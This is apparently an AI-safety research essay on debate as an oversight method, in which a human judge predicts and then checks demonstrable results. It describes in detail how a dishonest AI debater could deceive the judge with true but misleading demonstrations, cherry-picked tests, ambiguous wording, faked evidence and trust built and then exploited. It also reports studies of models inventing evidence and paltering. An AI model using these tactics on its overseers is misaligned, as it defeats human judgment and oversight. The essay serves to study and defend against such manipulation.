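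Madalina Vlasceanu, Michael Morais and Alin Coman came closer to what a debater would need, because they measured belief in statements that the figures supported but did not prove. In the two experiments reported in *The Effect of Prediction Error on Belief Update Across the Political Spectrum*, 704 and 1,073 American adults rated how far they believed 36 statements. Some then predicted a piece of evidence about each statement before seeing it, while the others just saw it, and everyone rated the statements again. Dolan (2021), in *Triggering large prediction errors helps to change false beliefs*, gives an example. To challenge the belief that the American justice system is fair to minorities, the researcher asks how many times more likely a Black American is to go to prison than a white American for a similar crime, and then reveals that the answer is five.

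People changed their beliefs more when their predictions were further off. People who made large errors also changed their beliefs more than people who made no prediction. Both results held for Democrats and Republicans, whichever side would favour the statement.

The first result would appear even among ideal reasoners, since someone who guesses "twice" has more to learn from the figure than someone who guesses "four times". The second may partly have the same cause, because the group that made no predictions included people who would have guessed well. Even so, these adults changed their minds about contested statements in one sitting, as a debate judge would have to do.

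In *Surprise, Surprise* (Munnich, Ranney and Song, 2007), 14 high-school students gave a range outside which a figure would surprise them and said how confident they were in it. The researchers combined these answers into a score that ran from 1, for a student who was 95% confident and right, to 10, for one who was 95% confident and wrong. The scores predicted how surprised the students said they were when they saw the answer. A debate could use the same two questions to find out, before the result appears, which outcomes the judge considers very unlikely. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, participants in 63 countries guessed what share of their compatriots would call climate change a global emergency, then saw the result of a survey, so the procedure is simple enough to run online in many countries.

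None of these experiments included an opponent to argue that the figures were irrelevant or misleading, and participants had no reason to doubt the researchers who supplied the figures. The experiments also provide little evidence about the link between a figure and a claim, which participants usually had to make on their own. *Increased Wisdom From the Ashes of Ignorance and Surprise*, a review by Ranney, Munnich and Lamprey, covers surprising numbers and explanations of how something works as ways to change minds, and a debater could offer both.

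### Would it fit in the time?

A classroom demonstration with a prediction took 13 minutes at Harvard, and OpenAI's team gave a judge 10 minutes. These times are close enough that a debate with one short test looks feasible.

Carro and colleagues used debates of at most 600 words, which take about three minutes to read. The judge might need a minute to understand the question about the tubs and record an answer, and another to read what both debaters say each outcome would imply. Floating the tubs takes perhaps three minutes once they are on the table, and the closing link and reply take one more. That comes to nine minutes, with no time allowed for finding a second tub or repeating the test. If the result is a sum or a quotation, checking it takes seconds, and the whole exchange could fit in six or seven minutes.

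*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to decide a yes-or-no question correctly. It finds that this number is small even for complex tasks, so in theory a judge needs to read very little. But the measure leaves out the time she needs to be convinced by what she reads. A person who is sure that the bubble matters may need more time to accept one sentence about displaced water than a page she agrees with.

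Training can require far more verdicts than people can supply, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human judge's decisions and letting it judge most debates. A model judge can run a program, do a sum or check a quotation, but it can't do a physical experiment such as floating a tub. For most of training, the useful results would therefore be those a computer can produce. Home experiments would suit a small sample of debates with human judges.

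### Claims without a quick result

Many disputes can't be tested in three minutes. Kovařík and Carey contrast questions whose answers anyone can check, such as the solution to a set of equations, with questions such as which of two immigration policies would benefit society more. A policy's effects take years to appear, and even then people would disagree about which were benefits. A debater can ask the judge to predict those effects but can't show her the outcome during the debate.

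Other claims concern things that nobody can now observe, such as what a dead politician privately intended, or how a coin landed before someone put it back in a pocket. Some tests are too dangerous to run, such as mixing two cleaning products to see whether they give off poisonous gas. Kovařík and Carey suggest extending their model to experiments with harmful side effects.

Claims about small differences in probability are also hard to demonstrate. Suppose one debater says that a drug cuts the death rate from an illness from 10% to 8%, and the other says it does nothing. If the judge sees one treated patient survive, she learns almost nothing, because the probability of survival is 0.92 on the first account and 0.90 on the second, a likelihood ratio of 1.02. If the drug works as claimed, she would need to see about 950 patients on average to get as much evidence as the two tubs provide.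 A debater can report a trial of that size, but the judge then has to trust whoever ran it.

Debaters could still look for a smaller checkable claim within a large dispute, such as what a trial report says or whether a table adds up. This is useful when the opponent's case depends on that detail, but otherwise a striking result may only distract the judge. Someone who thinks that immigrants arriving each year make up 10% of the population will be astonished to learn that the figure is 0.3%. But if two debaters both know the true figure and disagree about what a new policy would do to wages, the figure is equally likely whichever of them is right. A judge who gave one debater a 20% chance of being right before learning it should therefore not change that estimate.

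## Could a dishonest debater use the same method?

A judge can check a result herself and still reach the wrong verdict because of it. In the ice cube exchange, the honest debater asked a question, let the judge make a wrong prediction and then showed her a true result. A dishonest debater can do the same if he finds a true result that seems to support his false claim.

### A rope around the Earth

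Suppose a rope fits tightly around the equator of a perfectly round Earth, a distance of 40,000 kilometres. Someone adds one metre to the rope and raises it to the same height all the way round. Most people expect a gap too small to see, because a metre is tiny compared with 40,000 kilometres. The gap is actually about 16 centimetres.

A circle's circumference is 2π*r*, so lengthening the rope by *L* increases the circle's radius by *L*/2π, whatever the circle's size. The judge can check this on a calculator. Dividing 40,000,000 by 2π gives 6,366,197.72, and dividing 40,000,001 by 2π gives 6,366,197.88.

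Now suppose the debate is about whether the ground would rise noticeably if the Earth's surface area grew by one square metre and the Earth stayed round. The judge and the honest debater both think it wouldn't. The dishonest debater first asks the judge to predict the result of the rope puzzle. She writes "no visible gap, 90%", does the division and finds that she was badly wrong. He then tells her that intuition fails when people add a little to something huge, that the size of the sphere makes no difference, and that area works the same way.

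It doesn't, because a sphere's surface area is 4π*r*². Adding a small area *a* raises the surface by about *a*/(8π*r*), and this time the radius does not cancel out. For the Earth, 8π*r* is about 160 million metres, so adding one square metre raises the surface by about 6 nanometres, roughly a ten-thousandth of the width of a human hair. The judge's first intuition was right, and she gave it up because of a completely accurate demonstration.

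The dishonest debater could add a second true demonstration. A basketball has a radius of about 12 centimetres, and a spherical cover with one square metre more surface area would sit about 19 centimetres from the ball on every side. If the judge has just learned from the rope that size doesn't matter, she may take this as proof that the same would happen with the Earth.

An ideal reasoner would ignore the rope, because the gap is 16 centimetres whichever debater is right about the area. But the judge has just misjudged one question about a huge sphere, so she has some reason to distrust her next guess about one. The dishonest debater chose a question where that distrust misleads her.

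### Selected, ambiguous and staged results

A debater can also search for a helpful result. Suppose a kind of test has a 10% chance of supporting a false claim and a 95% chance of supporting a true one. A judge who sees one favourable result would multiply the claim's odds by 9.5. But if the debater privately ran 20 such tests, he had an 88% chance of finding at least one favourable result even if his claim was false. A judge who knew this should multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

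Selective evidence can mislead a judge even when it comes from both sides. In the formal model by Kovařík and Carey, the judge updates as if nobody had chosen the evidence, and each debater presents the strongest facts for his own side. Suppose ten modest facts each double the odds that a claim is true, and two striking facts each divide the odds by eight. Starting from even odds, all twelve together give odds of 1,024/64, or 16 to 1 in favour of the claim. If each debater has time for only two facts, the judge ends at 4/64, or 16 to 1 against it. The honest side pulls ahead only if each debater has time for at least seven facts. A debate with one short demonstration per side would therefore favour whoever has the most striking fact.

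The dishonest debater may instead leave a question vague and settle its meaning afterwards. For example, he asks whether one extra square metre would lift the ground, and the judge answers no. He then shows her a calculation that the ground rises by 6 nanometres and tells her she was wrong. She had taken "lift" to mean a noticeable rise, but he now counts any rise at all. Cross-examination could expose this, because a copy of the debater would have to define "lift" before seeing the judge's answer.

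Finally, he may stage or generate a film of an experiment that never happened. No study here tested fake films in a debate, but current models invent evidence in text when their instructions allow it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told four models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. False claims made up 40.7% of the relevant claims by Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% of Grok 4's and 88.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The figure for GPT-5.2 was 3.6%, because it mostly argued against the conspiracy theory.

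### Winning trust, then using it

A trick question may also make the judge doubt herself in general, or trust the person who showed her she was wrong. The closest evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 tricky questions, half about physics, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

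In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. On that question, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had seen the correct answer after each of the first four conversations, two of which were about questions they had confidently got wrong. The adviser talked 67% of them out of their correct answer if it had been right all four times, and 21% if it had been wrong all four times. Among participants who never saw the correct answers, the adviser that had been right all four times persuaded only 38%.

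This closely resembles the rope manoeuvre. The adviser shows the participant that she is wrong, a trustworthy source confirms it, and the adviser then uses the trust gained to defend a falsehood. However, the participants had no opponent to warn them and were not paid for being right.

In this experiment, less confident participants were easier to persuade. If lowering a judge's confidence by 30 points had the same effect as her starting 30 points lower, a debater's chance of changing her mind would rise from 20% to about 37%. Jones and colleagues didn't lower anyone's confidence deliberately, so this is an extrapolation. They also found that true answers were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already confident. A trick question might therefore remove this advantage by making the judge less confident.

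### How persuasive are AI systems?

AI systems now persuade better than skilled people do, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of people who tried to change strangers' opinions on British policy, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points more.

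The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion was also more closely related to the number of checkable claims than to the number of accurate ones. People could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that their partner had lied.

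These findings support tight word limits in debate. They also suggest that a judge will often miss a falsehood unless she checks it or the opponent points it out. The effects shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this doesn't protect a debate judge, because she votes immediately.

In a debate, both sides are AI systems, so it matters more whether these skills work as well for false claims as for true ones. Costello and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not significant.

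They then told the model to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. This increase was smaller than before partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. When it did as instructed, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. It could no longer invent evidence, so it chose suggestive facts and left out the context. Psychologists call this **paltering**, the use of true statements to create a false impression. *JANUS* (2026), which evaluates how language models distort while staying close to the facts, builds on a 2017 study of paltering by Rogers and colleagues.

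A rule that every demonstration must be true would therefore help the honest debater a good deal, but would not stop a dishonest one.

### Rhetoric in a debate with an opponent

All these people talked to one persuader at a time. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University (October 2026), tested manipulation in two-sided debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each model had three turns, to set the scene, make its case and reply, and both had to keep to the facts of the story.

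The researchers then rewrote one side's case and reply in one of four ways. They placed favourable information early to anchor the judge's view, made the speech longer, added logical fallacies, or added technical jargon. For each story, they made two versions of each change for the side accusing the culprit and two for the side accusing the innocent suspect. With one unaltered debate per story, this made 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

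The researchers had 400 people each judge one debate, then excluded those who read too fast or failed a question about the story, which left 369. Participants earned a bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). If judges would otherwise split evenly, the manipulated side would win about 59% of the time.

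| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% confidence interval | p, before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |

No single manipulation had a significant effect, which is unsurprising with about 80 judges for each. The four estimates are similar, and the study found no evidence that they differ.

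Two features of the design may have made the effect larger than it would be in a real debate. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six language-model judges and pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never replied to the rewritten arguments or pointed out a fallacy. Such replies might have weakened the effect, because the 30% of judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest.

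The judges made no predictions and the debaters had no results to show, so the study didn't directly test elicited predictions. It does show that an opposing case doesn't by itself protect a judge from manipulation, even when the underlying facts stay the same. A misleading demonstration could have a larger effect, because the judge would actually experience being wrong, or a smaller one, because the opponent would have a definite question and result to attack.

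Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is mildly encouraging for the use of checkable results, but the first group may have read more carefully or had stories in which the physical evidence was clearer.

### Testing the safeguards

One safeguard is to let the opponent contest the question before the judge answers. This works well against ambiguity. If the honest debater insists that "lift" means "lift by at least a millimetre", the 6 nanometres support her side. She can also object that the rope question is about length, not area.

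But the dishonest debater can object too. He can call every honest question unclear, as the dishonest side did in OpenAI's debates, or spoil a demonstration by telling the judge what will happen. An objection may also take longer to answer than to make. Kovařík and Carey describe a debater who reveals a true fact that seems to refute the other answer, so the opponent has to spend several turns explaining why it doesn't. Those turns are used up, and the judge has learned nothing that helps decide between the answers. It might help to allow objections only to a question's wording, and to require the objector to supply a better question, which the judge would also answer.

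A stricter safeguard is for the debaters to agree on a test's relevance before they see the result. In the ice cube exchange, both debaters say in advance what each outcome would imply. Under the stricter safeguard, they would also predict the outcome, and the judge would count the test only if their predictions differed. Both debaters know that the rope rises 16 centimetres and that the cover stands 19 centimetres off the basketball, so their predictions would match and the judge would reject both demonstrations before they could mislead her.

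This rule is good at stopping bad tests, but the dishonest debater can also use it to block some good ones. He correctly predicts that the two tubs will raise the water equally, then says that tubs are nothing like melting ice. The test no longer counts, although his admission about the tubs stands. The honest debater then has to argue for the connection in words, without a surprising result to help her.

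**Letting each side demonstrate** allows the honest debater to answer the rope example. She can ask the judge how much extra area it would take to raise the ground by 16 centimetres. The judge can calculate 4π*r*² for both radii and find that it takes about 25 square kilometres. She has to ask for the area, rather than for the height gained from one extra square metre, because an ordinary calculator would lose that square metre in rounding when adding it to the Earth's 510 trillion.

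This kind of correction can be powerful. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the model argued for a conspiracy theory, and a second conversation then rebutted its false claims. The second conversation reduced belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But the participants also learned that the first conversation had misled them, and nobody argued against the correction, whereas in a debate the dishonest side would.

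Equal numbers of demonstrations don't solve the selection problem either, as the example of the twelve facts shows. The speaking order may also matter. In the formal model the last speaker has the advantage, and Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the order as a check. If the outcome changes much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. They also note that in real debates the first speaker might benefit by framing the question.

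The detective debates fit that suspicion. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, Liu and colleagues never varied the speaking order within a story. The truthful side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could mean that the first two mysteries were easier. Developers could check whether order matters in their own debates by running each one in both orders.

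The last safeguard is for **the judge to check results independently**. This protects against faked films if she can repeat the experiment or get the film from someone she trusts. It doesn't help with the rope, which she has already checked.

Some demonstrations mislead even when the judge does them with her own hands. In one puzzle, she cuts a square of 8 by 8 centimetres into four pieces and rearranges them into a rectangle of 5 by 13. The area seems to grow from 64 to 65 square centimetres. The extra square centimetre is a gap along the diagonal, little more than a millimetre wide, and anyone cutting by hand would put a gap that size down to imprecise cutting. A dishonest debater could use this to argue that rearranging a shape can change its area, and repeating the experiment would only strengthen the judge's belief.

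Checking may also help a dishonest debater by making him look reliable. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, seeing the correct answers protected people from an adviser that had been wrong, but made them more vulnerable to one that had been right. A judge could partly avoid this by giving no credit for results that both debaters predicted.

### Does the truth keep an advantage?

With all four safeguards, the honest debater keeps one advantage when the judge can test the disputed claim itself. She can show that it takes 25 square kilometres to lift the ground by 16 centimetres, and the dishonest debater can't produce a true result that contradicts this. He can only demonstrate something related, with a rope or a basketball for example, and has to lie about how it applies to the disputed claim, so his opponent knows to check that step.

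Sometimes the judge can test only facts related to the disputed claim, not the claim itself, as in a dispute about the effects of an immigration policy. Both debaters must then argue from those facts to their conclusions, and the honest debater's advantage shrinks or disappears. This is worrying because, according to the evidence on persuasion, people do not reliably notice when true statements are used to support a false conclusion.

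The value of the method also depends on how often judges' first intuitions are right. Suppose that the honest debater can correct a wrong intuition 60% of the time, while a dishonest debater can overturn a right one only 30% of the time. On questions where 20% of judges start out right, the method raises accuracy to 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 62%. On questions where 90% start out right, it lowers accuracy to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 69%. In this example, the method lowers accuracy whenever more than two thirds of judges start out right, even though the honest debater succeeds twice as often as the dishonest one.

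Developers could restrict the method to questions that usually fool people, but they would have to know in advance which ones those are. The judge's own confidence does not reliably identify them. Jones and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.
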